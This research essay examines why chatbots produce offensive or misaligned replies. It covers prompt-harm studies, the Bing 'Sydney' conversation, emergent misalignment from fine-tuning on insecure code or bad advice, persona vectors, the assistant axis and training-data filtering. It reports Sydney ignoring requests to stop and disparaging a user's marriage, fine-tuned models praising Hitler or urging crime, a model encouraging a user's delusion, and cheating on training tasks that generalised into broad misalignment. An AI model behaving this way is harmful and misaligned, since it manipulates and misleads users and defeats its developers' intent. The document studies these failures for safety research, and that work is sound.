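Comparing the two scores separates harm that the prompt already contained from harm that the model added. Of the 141 harmful replies, 101 were no more harmful than their prompts. The other 40 were more harmful, and 32 of those followed safe prompts. However, the harm that models added to safe prompts was mostly mild. Raters gave 29 of these 32 replies the lowest harmful score and none the highest. All seven replies with the highest score followed prompts that were already harmful, so the view that users are to blame is best supported for the most harmful replies.

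Many of the 32 replies may not have been offensive. One safe prompt was a single sentence describing the thumbscrew as a torture instrument from early modern Europe. GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 replied by explaining how the device crushed people's fingers and why interrogators used it. The raters scored this as moderately violent, although the same explanation would be ordinary in a museum guide.

The hate category is closer to what most people mean by an offensive reply. Raters marked 37 replies as hateful, 24 to the 329 hateful prompts and 13 to the other 921. But Hu and colleagues report that these replies tended to refute hateful claims. The raters had made much the same mistake as a toxicity classifier, or at least used a definition with the same effect. Even the rate of 13 in 921, or 1.4%, therefore probably overstates how often the models produced hateful replies to prompts that weren't hateful.

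In another example, a prompt insulted the chatbot with a slur against disabled people, but GPT-5.1 did not mirror the insult. It offered to help and invited the user to explain what was going on if they felt frustrated or angry. Overall, 93% of the hateful prompts got replies that raters did not consider hateful, even without filters or a system prompt. Later training can evidently stop a model from returning an insult, which Sejnowski's account doesn't allow for.

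These percentages don't measure how often people get harmful replies in practice, because more than two-thirds of the prompts were harmful and the annotators wrote even the safe ones with the harm categories in mind. The study also used only single messages, so it could not detect whether users can gradually steer a chatbot toward harmful replies over a conversation.

A second experiment in the same paper is more useful for comparing models. Hu and colleagues gave six models the same 600 public prompts and had GPT-5 grade the replies. Grok 4 gave harmful replies to 27% of the harmful prompts and 14% of the safe ones, compared with 14% and 8% for GPT-5. The open model gpt-oss-120b gave harmful replies slightly more often to safe prompts (8.6%) than to harmful ones (7.4%).

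That last result depends on an unreliable grader, GPT-5. When it graded replies that people had already rated, the human raters agreed with only 23% of its harm labels. Three-quarters of the public prompts came from a test of whether models refuse safe requests that sound dangerous, so accurate answers often contain alarming words. The rates are therefore much too high to apply to ordinary use. The differences between models are more informative, because all six answered the same prompts and had the same grader.

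### How much the same prompt affects different models

In a larger study, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested whether different models fail on the same prompts. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven fairly small open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, yielding 41,944 usable prompt-reply pairs. Another model judged whether each reply complied with a malicious request, and two people checked 1,050 of the pairs.

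The models did not all fail on the same prompts. At least one model failed on 509 of the prompts, but exactly one failed on 159 of these, and all seven failed on only 18. The failure rate ranged from 1.5% for the larger Qwen model to 6.2% for the largest Gemma model.

It would be easy to conclude that the prompt hardly matters, but the numbers contradict this too. Suppose each model failed at its own rate, p, on prompts chosen at random. The expected number of prompts on which at least one model failed would be

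6,000 × [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₇)] ≈ 1,370

and there would almost certainly be none on which all seven failed. The failures actually fell on far fewer prompts, so some prompts were much riskier than others for several models at once. On average, a prompt that caused any failure caused three. Prompts and weights both affected the outcome, as the counterfactual test led us to expect.

Related models also failed on the same prompts. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no other model did. Models in a family share both training data and training methods, so this could support either the training-data view or the view that developers are to blame. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the study used only one reply from each model to each prompt.

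The study is weaker evidence about harmless prompts. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as harmful only if it complied with a prompt's malicious intent, which a harmless prompt does not have. Their definition would not clearly cover an insulting reply to a request for a recipe. Many of their malicious prompts also asked for dangerous instructions or tried to override a model's rules, which need not involve offensive language.

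### Early evidence from forum comments

The most direct evidence that harmless prompts can get offensive replies comes from much older chatbots. In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) sampled a million comments each from 4chan and Reddit and sent them one at a time to two public chatbots, a small version of BlenderBot and a model called TwitterBot. The 4chan comments came from /pol/, a politics board known for its toxicity, and the Reddit comments came from four forums. The researchers counted any text that scored at least 0.5 on Perspective as toxic.

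Each conversation contained a single comment, so the user could not gradually steer the chatbot toward an offensive reply. The software also searched for the most probable reply instead of picking one at random, so random selection could not explain an offensive reply.

With the 4chan comments, 5.21% of BlenderBot's exchanges and 2.68% of TwitterBot's consisted of a non-toxic comment followed by a toxic reply. The paper's text describes these as percentages of the toxic replies, but its table shows that they are percentages of all the exchanges. BlenderBot gave toxic replies to 7% of the non-toxic comments and 11% of the toxic ones, while TwitterBot did so for 4% and 15%. Non-toxic comments from Reddit led to toxic replies less than 2% of the time on every forum.

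Some of the 4chan comments were harmless. When BlenderBot was asked "What was their conversation about?", it replied that the conversation was about how the user was a bad person. A question about what *The Simpsons* meant by something led to an insult against Jews. Neither question mentioned Jews or invited abuse, so it is hard to say that the user caused these replies.

The classifier also rated some offensive comments as harmless. One asked whether the chatbot would party with a Jew. Many people would find that offensive, but it scored 0.35. Questions about race and politics were common among the non-toxic comments that drew toxic replies. The 7% and 4% figures therefore overstate how often these chatbots insulted someone who had written nothing objectionable.

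Both chatbots learned from a large collection of Reddit conversations, which fits the training-data view. They were also much smaller than current chatbots and had far less additional training. Their results show that a model can answer a harmless question with abuse, but not how often current models do so.

Toxic comments came before about 38% of BlenderBot's toxic replies and 62% of TwitterBot's, although both chatbots had received the same comments from 4chan. The share of offensive replies that users seem to provoke therefore depends on the chatbot as well as the users, which undermines its common use in assigning blame.

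### Why the users' share depends on the model

Suppose two chatbots, A and B, each receive 100,000 prompts, of which 3% are offensive. Both reply offensively to 0.2% of the harmless prompts, but A replies offensively to 40% of the offensive prompts and B to only 2%.

| Chatbot | Offensive replies to 3,000 offensive prompts | Offensive replies to 97,000 harmless prompts | Share that follow offensive prompts |
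|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 194 | 86% |
| B | 60 | 194 | 24% |

B is plainly the better chatbot. It produces 254 offensive replies, compared with A's 1,394, and it is no more likely than A to respond offensively to a harmless prompt. The share of offensive replies that were unprovoked makes A look better, at 14% for A and 76% for B, but only because A gives so many more provoked ones.

In general, if q is the proportion of prompts that are offensive, a is the rate of offensive replies to those prompts, and h is the rate for harmless prompts, then

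users' share = q × a / [q × a + (1 − q) × h]

Users and developers both influence this share. Developers can reduce a, the rate of offensive replies to offensive prompts, by training a model to resist provocation. The remaining offensive replies then look less like the users' fault. Users can change q, the proportion of prompts that are offensive. If q were only 1%, A's figure would fall from 86% to 67% without any change to the chatbot.

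A small classifier error can also distort the results. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.2% of replies to harmless prompts would count 194 offensive replies even if there were none. For B, false alarms could account for three-quarters of the replies flagged as offensive. As a chatbot gets better at resisting provocation, its measured record depends more on the classifier's accuracy.

For the same reason, the 30% and 45% calculated from ShareChat depend on the chatbots in the collection, the people who shared the conversations and the tools that scored them. The rates a and h would be more informative than the users' share, because h measures how often chatbots are offensive to someone who has done nothing to invite it.

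### What the reporter asked Sydney

The best-known case of a chatbot seeming to misbehave unprovoked is Bing's conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose in February 2023. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) wrote that the chatbot declared its love for him "out of nowhere". The full transcript, which the newspaper published, shows that he had done more to invite the declaration than that phrase suggests, but little to invite what followed.

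Roose asked for the bizarre replies that Bing gave about its shadow self, Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people repress. He began with questions about Bing's code name, its rules and what caused it stress, and brought up the shadow self in about his fifteenth message. Bing answered that it might not have one. Roose urged it to imagine one and to be "as unfiltered as possible", and it wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When he asked which destructive acts would satisfy its shadow self, it listed hacking, propaganda and manipulating users.

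A safety filter twice deleted Bing's answers to these questions. Bing then asked to change the subject. When Roose pressed on "as a friend", Bing called him pushy and manipulative and told him to leave it alone. Bing was responding to pressure from Roose, and its complaint was partly reasonable.

They made up, and the conversation turned to lighter subjects. Bing then ended a reply by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. He said he trusted and liked it, and Bing offered to tell him a secret. Roose asked for one it had never told anyone. It replied that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him.

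Littman therefore had good reason to call the result a self-fulfilling prophecy. A reader who saw only the earlier messages might well have expected an emotional confession. But Bing had also helped to produce those messages. It had asked Roose whether he liked it and suggested the secret, so each side was prompting the other. A classifier that averaged the two sides' scores would not have detected this mutual influence.

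Roose's next prompts were harmless, and several explicitly asked Bing to stop, but it kept talking about love. When he said the conversation was getting uncomfortable and asked to change the topic, Bing said it wanted to talk about love. When he said he was married, it replied that he and his wife did not love each other. He then brought up films and programming languages, and Bing turned both subjects back to love.

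Persona drift is a plausible explanation, because nearly every message Bing sent after the declaration ended with the same questions about whether Roose believed, trusted and liked Bing. Roose's early questions may have started the drift, but by then Bing's replies were shaped in large part by its own earlier text.

The night before Roose's column appeared, Microsoft published a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge*, in which it attributed strange replies in general to chats of 15 or more questions. It said that long chats could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes tried to reflect the user's tone. Microsoft added that most people would not encounter the problem because it took a lot of prompting.

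The first reason doesn't explain the transcript well, because Bing's replies usually addressed the question Roose had asked. Late in the conversation, he asked for help buying a rake, and it gave him sensible advice on materials, size and handles. A few messages later, it wrote again that it wanted to love him. The second reason explains the replies about a shadow self better than the attack on Roose's marriage, since his tone had been friendly.

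It is also unclear from the conversation whether its length caused Bing's replies. Roose introduced the shadow self at almost exactly the point where Microsoft said trouble began, so the subject changed just as the chat became long. Microsoft could have tested the two separately by asking about Jung after 15 questions about gardening, and again at the start of a new chat. It could also have replayed the conversation up to the secret a hundred times to see how often Bing declared its love. If it did either, it did not publish the results.

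Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the length and range of the chat might have contributed, but that he didn't know why Bing had confessed its love. He also said that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But Sydney had already unsettled users months before the February launch, according to Fortune (2023).

Microsoft soon limited users to five exchanges per chat and 50 per day. Announcing the change in its *The new Bing & Edge* series, Microsoft reported that the vast majority of people found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The five-exchange limit would have ended Roose's conversation well before he mentioned Jung, and more than 35 messages before the declaration of love.

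A limit of five exchanges would not necessarily have prevented a different kind of failure from the same week. Fortune (2023) reported that Bing insisted to some testers that the year was 2022, and told them to "change their attitude" when they tried to correct it. Correcting a date is a harmless prompt, and an argument over one easily fits within that limit.

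## How later training can bring out characters learned from web text

Bing declared its love for Roose even though he had asked it to stop, and it did not sound like the polite assistant Microsoft meant to release. One theory of such behaviour comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to imitate many characters from web text during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, a helpful assistant. In their account, the other characters remain in the weights, and a user's prompt, a developer's instruction or further training can bring one back. OpenAI describes its models similarly in *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

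If a model's predictions behave like a weighted average over characters, web text supplies most of the characters, later training sets their starting weights, and the context shifts those weights. Sejnowski's mirror hypothesis covers only the effect of context. The weighted-average theory could also explain how an instruction not to fear giving offence led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025, if the instruction fitted an extremist much better than an assistant.

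This theory can easily explain any bad reply after the fact, so it needs to be tested on a surprising prediction. It predicts that training a model in one narrow bad habit, which a malicious character would have and a helpful assistant would not, will make the model behave maliciously in general. This should happen even if the new training data contains nothing hateful and users ask harmless questions.

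### Insecure code and praise for Hitler

Jan Betley and colleagues, supervised by the AI researcher Owain Evans, observed this in early 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw, and then asked it about other things. Understanding AI reports that when asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, the model named Hitler, Goebbels and Himmler. Asked for a wish, it answered that it wanted to destroy the world. The group called this effect emergent misalignment. Before publishing, Evans asked AI safety researchers to guess the results, and few if any guessed correctly.

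Two control runs support the theory. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. A helpful assistant would write insecure code for a teacher who asked for it, but only a careless or hostile one would give it to a user without telling them.

Some arithmetic shows how training could have this result. Suppose the assistant character would write a certain piece of sabotaged code with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a malicious character with a probability of 1 in 2. If the malicious character has 1% of the weight, the model gives the code a probability of

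0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.006

which means a training penalty (−log P) of 5.1. Raising the malicious character's weight to 50% reduces the penalty to 1.4, so training favours that change, and the change also affects answers about dinner parties. But training could reduce the penalty at least as much by teaching the assistant to write insecure code while it stays pleasant about everything else. Researchers had to run experiments to find out which of these happens.

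Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models. They trained each one on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, and a control copy on good answers to the same kind of question. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions 30 times each. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and they counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

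| Model | Bad medical answers | Bad legal answers | Bad security answers | Highest rate for a control copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 24% | 27% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 21% | 27% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 17% | 19% | 0.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35% | 25% | 27% | 0% |

A control rate of 0.4% is one answer in 240. The dataset also excluded everything that safety classifiers flagged, so the harmful training answers had passed those classifiers. Training data can therefore pass a safety screen and still leave a model misaligned.

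These percentages measure misaligned answers, which are not always offensive. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), counts an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes something illegal or unethical. For example, after training on bad car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly, which is terrible advice but insults nobody. The study's 44 test prompts include ten about health and only three that ask for opinions about humans. Betley's group had also chosen the prompts because they might draw out bad behaviour, so ordinary users would presumably see less of it.

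The OpenAI team found the effect after training on bad advice in all eight subjects it tried, from health to mathematics, but not after training on good advice. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests also became misaligned, so a loss of refusals can't fully explain the effect.

Another of the team's experiments gives better evidence that the malice came from what the model had already learned. A model trained on bad answers written by another model might pick up a hostile attitude from their wording. To avoid this, the team used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning. The model wrote its own answers and received only a score, which was higher for wrong answers. It still became broadly misaligned. Its written reasoning sometimes referred to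 playing a "bad boy persona", and some of the misaligned models mentioned DAN, the character ChatGPT users invented in 2022.

Prompts can have a similar effect. According to Vetter and colleagues, other researchers have produced broad misalignment without further training by putting examples of one narrow kind of bad answer in the prompt.

### OpenAI's toxic persona

Wang and colleagues looked for these characters inside GPT-4o by examining its activations, the lists of numbers a model computes for each token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network, to break the activations down into 2.1 million recurring patterns. Each pattern corresponds to a direction that researchers can add to or subtract from the activations while the model writes. The team picked the 1,000 patterns that had grown most after training on bad advice, then tested which ones changed the model's behaviour.

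Of the ten features that stood out, the strongest was one the team named the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every well-behaved one.

The team then searched a public collection of web pages for the passages that activated this pattern most strongly. These were mostly quotations from morally dubious people. In one, German airmen of the Second World War joke about firing on mansions. Another, from a news report on the Ernies, an Australian prize for the year's worst sexist remarks, quotes a slogan about rape. This passage condemns what it quotes, so a model could learn this character from a page that isn't hateful, just as it could learn a slur.

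Six of the other nine patterns involved sarcasm or satire, such as mock advice columns that recommend terrible ideas. This may be why misaligned models often sound like cartoon villains. Output calling for fires, floods and earthquakes sounds more like a parody of evil than like most real racists.

The effect is easy to reverse. The insecure-code model's misalignment score fell to 0.1% after 35 training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% after 35 steps on good health advice. If fine-tuning had built a malicious character from nothing, we might expect removing it to take more training.

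OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examines the patterns that had become weaker and reports that many of them involve explaining things and giving sensible advice. The pattern that had weakened most is especially active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Strengthening it again brought every misaligned model's misalignment score below 1%. Training on bad advice therefore seems to weaken the polite character as well as strengthen the nasty one.

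### How early the characters form

These experiments began with finished chatbots, so later training might have created some of the characters. Anthropic's persona vectors offer a way to check. Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced them in 2025, had a model answer questions while playing a character with some trait, such as cruelty, and again while playing one with the opposite trait. They averaged the activations for each set of answers and subtracted:

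persona vector = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite

Adding the vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also use the vector to detect changes in character during fine-tuning and to filter out training examples likely to cause them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait.

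Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied the method to 17 copies of the open model OLMo 3 7B saved at different points in pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex, who intends to cause harm, and had the model continue the story. They could extract an "evil" vector after only 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from these early copies also made the finished chatbot more malicious.

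This rules out later training as the origin of the evil direction in OLMo 3, and the team got similar results with a second model, Apertus 8B. Later training mainly weakened the traits. Fine-tuning on example conversations reduced only rudeness. The evil trait weakened at the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies.

The early vectors were still crude, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The rest of pretraining evidently refined the character considerably.

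### Conversations that move a model away from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and compared these roles with the default assistant. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the assistant, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. To measure this resemblance, the team subtracted the average activation for all the roles from the average for the default assistant, and called the resulting direction the assistant axis.

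The axis also works in base models. Pushing two of them towards the assistant end made them complete sentences such as "My job is to" more often as therapists and consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. The assistant therefore seems to be built largely from helpful humans who already appeared in the model's training text.

When the researchers pushed Llama and Gemma toward the other end of the axis, far from the assistant, both models wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Sydney's talk of wanting to be free and alive would have fit this style, although nobody has measured Sydney's activations.

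The team then tested which conversations move a model along the axis. Other AI models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The chatbots stayed close to the assistant character while they helped with programming and writing. They moved well away from it when users described emotional troubles or discussed the nature of AI, even though no user attempted a jailbreak. Demands that the model reflect on its own workings, emotional confessions, and requests to write in a particular voice had the strongest effects. Practical questions brought the model back, as a question about buying a rake briefly did with Bing.

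The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. This favours the view that users lead chatbots to drift over the idea that chatbots drift mainly because their own odd replies accumulate. But the two explanations are hard to separate, since a user's next message often responds to the chatbot's last one.

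Moving a model away from its assistant character makes harmful replies possible but not certain. The team gave Qwen a role in one turn and a harmful request in the next. The further the role had moved the model from the assistant, the more often it complied, but the reported correlations were moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles moved the model about equally far, but it complied more often as the demon. The axis therefore measures only how far the model has moved from its usual character, and its reply depends on the character it has adopted.

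In one simulated conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality. You're touching the edges of something real." The team replayed the conversation while preventing the activations from falling too far along the axis:

h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0) v

Here h is the activation, v is the assistant axis and h·v measures how far h lies along it. The formula adds v only when h·v falls below a minimum, τ, and adds just enough to bring it back to τ. With this limit in place, Qwen no longer encouraged the delusion. The same technique reduced harmful replies to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability.

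If a direction predicts bad behaviour and correcting it prevents the behaviour, the direction is probably part of the cause. But Lu and colleagues used simulated users and didn't test any of the most capable models of the time.

### Training on rude replies under an order to be rude

The control run with educational code suggests a way to train on offensive text without bringing out an offensive character. If an instruction in the prompt explains the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its usual character. In the earlier example, suppose a prompt asking for sabotaged code raises the assistant's probability of writing it from 0.001 to 0.4. The penalty is then 0.9, and raising the malicious character's weight from 1% to 50% would reduce it only to 0.8, whereas the same change reduced the penalty by 3.7 without the instruction.

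Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this with real web text. They selected 24,000 replies that were both persuasive and toxic from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. They then trained a base model, Qwen 2 7B, to write such replies. Each training prompt included an instruction to be nasty, such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post". Afterwards they removed the instruction and scored the model's replies with OpenAI's moderation tool.

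Four of the five instructions tested made the model less harassing than training without an instruction and asking for good behaviour afterwards. The fifth, which asked for a reply that would trigger a moderation system, did not. Strongly worded instructions worked better than mild ones, and irrelevant ones, such as a request to answer in English, worked less well. The model's replies also became slightly more persuasive. Instructions that made the model nastier before training generally protected it better (a correlation of 0.69), as we would expect if the instruction has to account for the rudeness.

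The result is evidence against a simple version of the training-data view, because models trained on the same toxic replies showed different amounts of toxicity afterwards, depending on the prompts paired with those replies. But developers can use the method only if they know in advance which behaviour they want to avoid. Preliminary experiments also suggested that it works less well as training goes on. When the team applied it to clean Reddit data, the model became worse at following instructions.

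Later studies found a more serious problem. The bad character was still in the model, and certain prompts could bring it out. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that on three datasets the method prevented misalignment in ordinary contexts, but the misalignment returned when a prompt resembled the training data or the inoculating instruction. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same weakness in a variant that marks bad examples with an invented word. The model's misalignment score was 0.21 with an ordinary prompt and as high as 0.51 when the prompt described the model as being in quarantine.

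Wichers and colleagues did not see this with the Reddit replies. When they asked both models to be mean, the inoculated one was less harassing. Even so, a developer who tests such a model only with ordinary prompts could miss how it responds to unusual ones.

### Whether the characters come from web text

A direction inside a network shows that the model can represent a toxic character, but not where the model learned about that character. The evidence from OLMo 3 narrows the source to pretraining. However, pretraining data can include books and code as well as web pages, so the model could have learned about toxic characters from villains in novels.

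Vetter and colleagues came closest to tracing the source. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated 23 directions that cause misalignment. Fan pages about fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and blog posts on political or moral quarrels ranked near the top. Some directions responded to a sarcastic tone whatever the subject. These are plausible sources, but a page about a villain would activate a villain direction even if the model had learned about villains somewhere else. The four models' training data is also secret, so the team searched a public collection instead.

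They then fine-tuned three of the models on documents from the top of the ranking, lightly tidied and each paired with a suitable prompt. At most 4.6% of the answers were misaligned, and 32% were incoherent in that run, which suggests that hateful or villainous web text isn't enough by itself to bring out the character. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Questions and answers based on randomly chosen documents produced 4.0% misalignment in the same model, so the villainous content mattered, but only when it was rewritten as questions and answers.

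The OpenAI team had a similar result with human writing. Training GPT-4o on people's wrong answers to maths problems, or on insecure code from real projects, produced less than 1% misalignment once the team excluded models that had become incoherent, and the toxic persona was barely active.

This is consistent with the experiments in which GPT-2 became more toxic after training on toxic web pages, because GPT-2 was a base model that learned to continue such pages. Emergent misalignment requires a chatbot to behave badly on subjects that its new training data did not cover. Vetter and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches the character, and that fine-tuning links it to the assistant's side of the conversation. Plain web pages would be less effective at creating that link because they don't look like a chatbot's answers. The team could not tell whether the question-and-answer format mattered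 or something about the way chatbots write. They also lacked the resources to test the idea directly by pretraining a model without the villain pages and checking whether the direction still forms.

### Other explanations

Alternatively, fine-tuning on anything unusual may simply damage the politeness a model learned after pretraining. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one about unpopular tastes in art and the other about excrement. About 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. A control dataset of good medical advice is an easier test, because chatbots already give such advice.

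Damage probably explains some of the effect but not all of it. OpenAI found that many of the helpful patterns that could repair a misaligned model did little to misalign a normal one when suppressed. Weakening the assistant is apparently not enough, and something else has to take its place. Anthropic researchers also found broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on its training tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts that the misalignment disappeared when they gave the model documents that broke the association between cheating and bad character. General damage alone would not explain this, because it should not depend on what the model has read about cheating.

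Another explanation does not depend on learned characters. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that behaving badly in general is a more stable solution than behaving badly on one task, and reduces the training penalty further. This would explain why training produces general bad behaviour even when the model could learn the narrow kind. The two explanations could both be true, because a familiar villain may make general bad behaviour easier to learn.

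There are also signs that the misaligned model is not playing one consistent villain. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data. The resulting models gave harmful answers, but some described themselves as misaligned and others as well behaved. The second group could be playing a hypocrite, so this doesn't refute the theory that training brings out a character, but the theory predicts less if it fits both results. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also weakens a model's ability to keep characters apart. After such training, models gave less consistent answers when they answered the same question repeatedly in the same role.

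Misalignment rates also depend on how answers are graded. Gupta and colleagues regraded one set of answers with different judges and cut-off scores, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Their 5% rate for harmless data therefore can't simply be subtracted from the 17% to 35% that Vetter and colleagues found. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark paper from November 2026, reports that two models with the same overall rate can also behave quite differently.

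The basic effect is well established. The same paper lists studies that produced it in models of many families and sizes, using several training methods. The evidence about the internal directions is narrower and comes mostly from GPT-4o and from open models with at most 70 billion weights, because outside researchers can't examine the activations of the leading commercial chatbots. Those chatbots have had much more training in staying in the assistant character, which may make it harder to displace.

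## Whether removing offensive web text helps, and how training data should be chosen

Removing the worst web pages before training has less support than one might expect as a way to prevent offensive replies, even if chatbots learn offensive language from those pages. Further training on mild text did make GPT-2 less toxic. The weaker support comes from later experiments, in which several teams trained models from scratch on collections with different amounts of toxic text.

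### What filtering does to a base model

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 base models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on different versions of two public collections, C4 and the Pile. C4 comes from Common Crawl, and the Pile mixes web pages with books, code and research papers. For some versions, they scored every document with Perspective and dropped those above a threshold. They measured how much toxic text each model wrote in response to prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. They also fine-tuned the models to recognise toxic text and to answer questions, and compared the results with those of a model trained on the unfiltered data.

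The table shows their results for C4. Higher scores in the two middle columns mean more toxic output.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41.8 | 84.6 | baseline | baseline |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3 | 81.1 | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8 | 71.3 | −1.6% | −1.2% |
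| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0 | 65.2 | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8 | 55.0 | −5.2% | −2.7% |

Filtering works, but it requires discarding a lot of text. Halving the score for non-toxic prompts meant removing 39% of the text, and the score for toxic prompts was still 55. Removing only the documents that scored above 0.95, about 2% of the text, made no overall difference.

The strictest filter also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Most of this loss was on DynaHate, a set of examples written to fool classifiers. The score on its hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while scores on two other tests fell by less than two points. The filtered model could apparently still recognise obvious hate but missed more disguised hate. Filtering out the 8% of text with the lowest toxicity scores instead improved recognition by 1.4% but increased toxic output by 15.6%.

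Training on less text could explain the weaker question answering, as the team acknowledges. But another of the team's filters, which kept pages resembling Wikipedia and books, removed over half of C4 and slightly improved the answers. So documents that Perspective scores as toxic seem to contain something useful. Many are long, and they tend to be better written than the rest.

Books can contribute more to toxic output than scraped web pages do. Removing books from the Pile, which make up 7% of the text, reduced toxic output by 6.2%. Removing Common Crawl pages, which make up 27%, reduced it by only 2.1%, and removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%. A developer who replaced scraped pages with novels might therefore end up with a more toxic model.

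The team trained only one model for each filter, so small differences in these results may be due to chance. It also used Perspective both to choose which documents to remove and to score the models' output, so a filtered model may seem less offensive than it is.

Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritise recognising toxicity, because later training can reduce toxic output. They had not tested that combination.

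### Adding 4chan posts on purpose

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained copies of OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on C4 text plus posts from 4chan, the forum whose comments had prompted abusive replies from BlenderBot. They raised the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text the same so that no model could do worse just because it had seen less ordinary writing. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

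They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic:

- **A polite instruction.** The prompt asked for respectful text without stereotypes.
- **Fine-tuning on examples.** The model learned to imitate good answers.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO).** The model learned from pairs of answers, and training made the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.
- **Steering.** The researchers shifted the model's activations away from toxicity while it wrote.

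The prompts came from *RealToxicityPrompts* and from ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about 13 groups of people. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Polite instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
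| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Training on 4chan made the base model more toxic, as the training-data view predicts. But after every treatment, the model trained on 4chan was less toxic than the one that wasn't. The advantage was small after fine-tuning on examples and large after DPO. This fits evidence from OLMo 3, whose "evil" trait weakened only when the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies. A model that only imitates polite answers may never need to learn what makes an answer offensive, whereas a model trained on pairs can learn from the difference between the two replies.

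Strong steering damaged the model's general language ability, which makes its score of 2.6 less impressive than it looks. On ordinary web text, the average penalty per token rose from 2.60 for the base model trained without 4chan data to 3.23 for the strongly steered model trained with it. This is like choosing among 25 equally likely tokens instead of 13 (e^3.23 ≈ 25 and e^2.60 ≈ 13).

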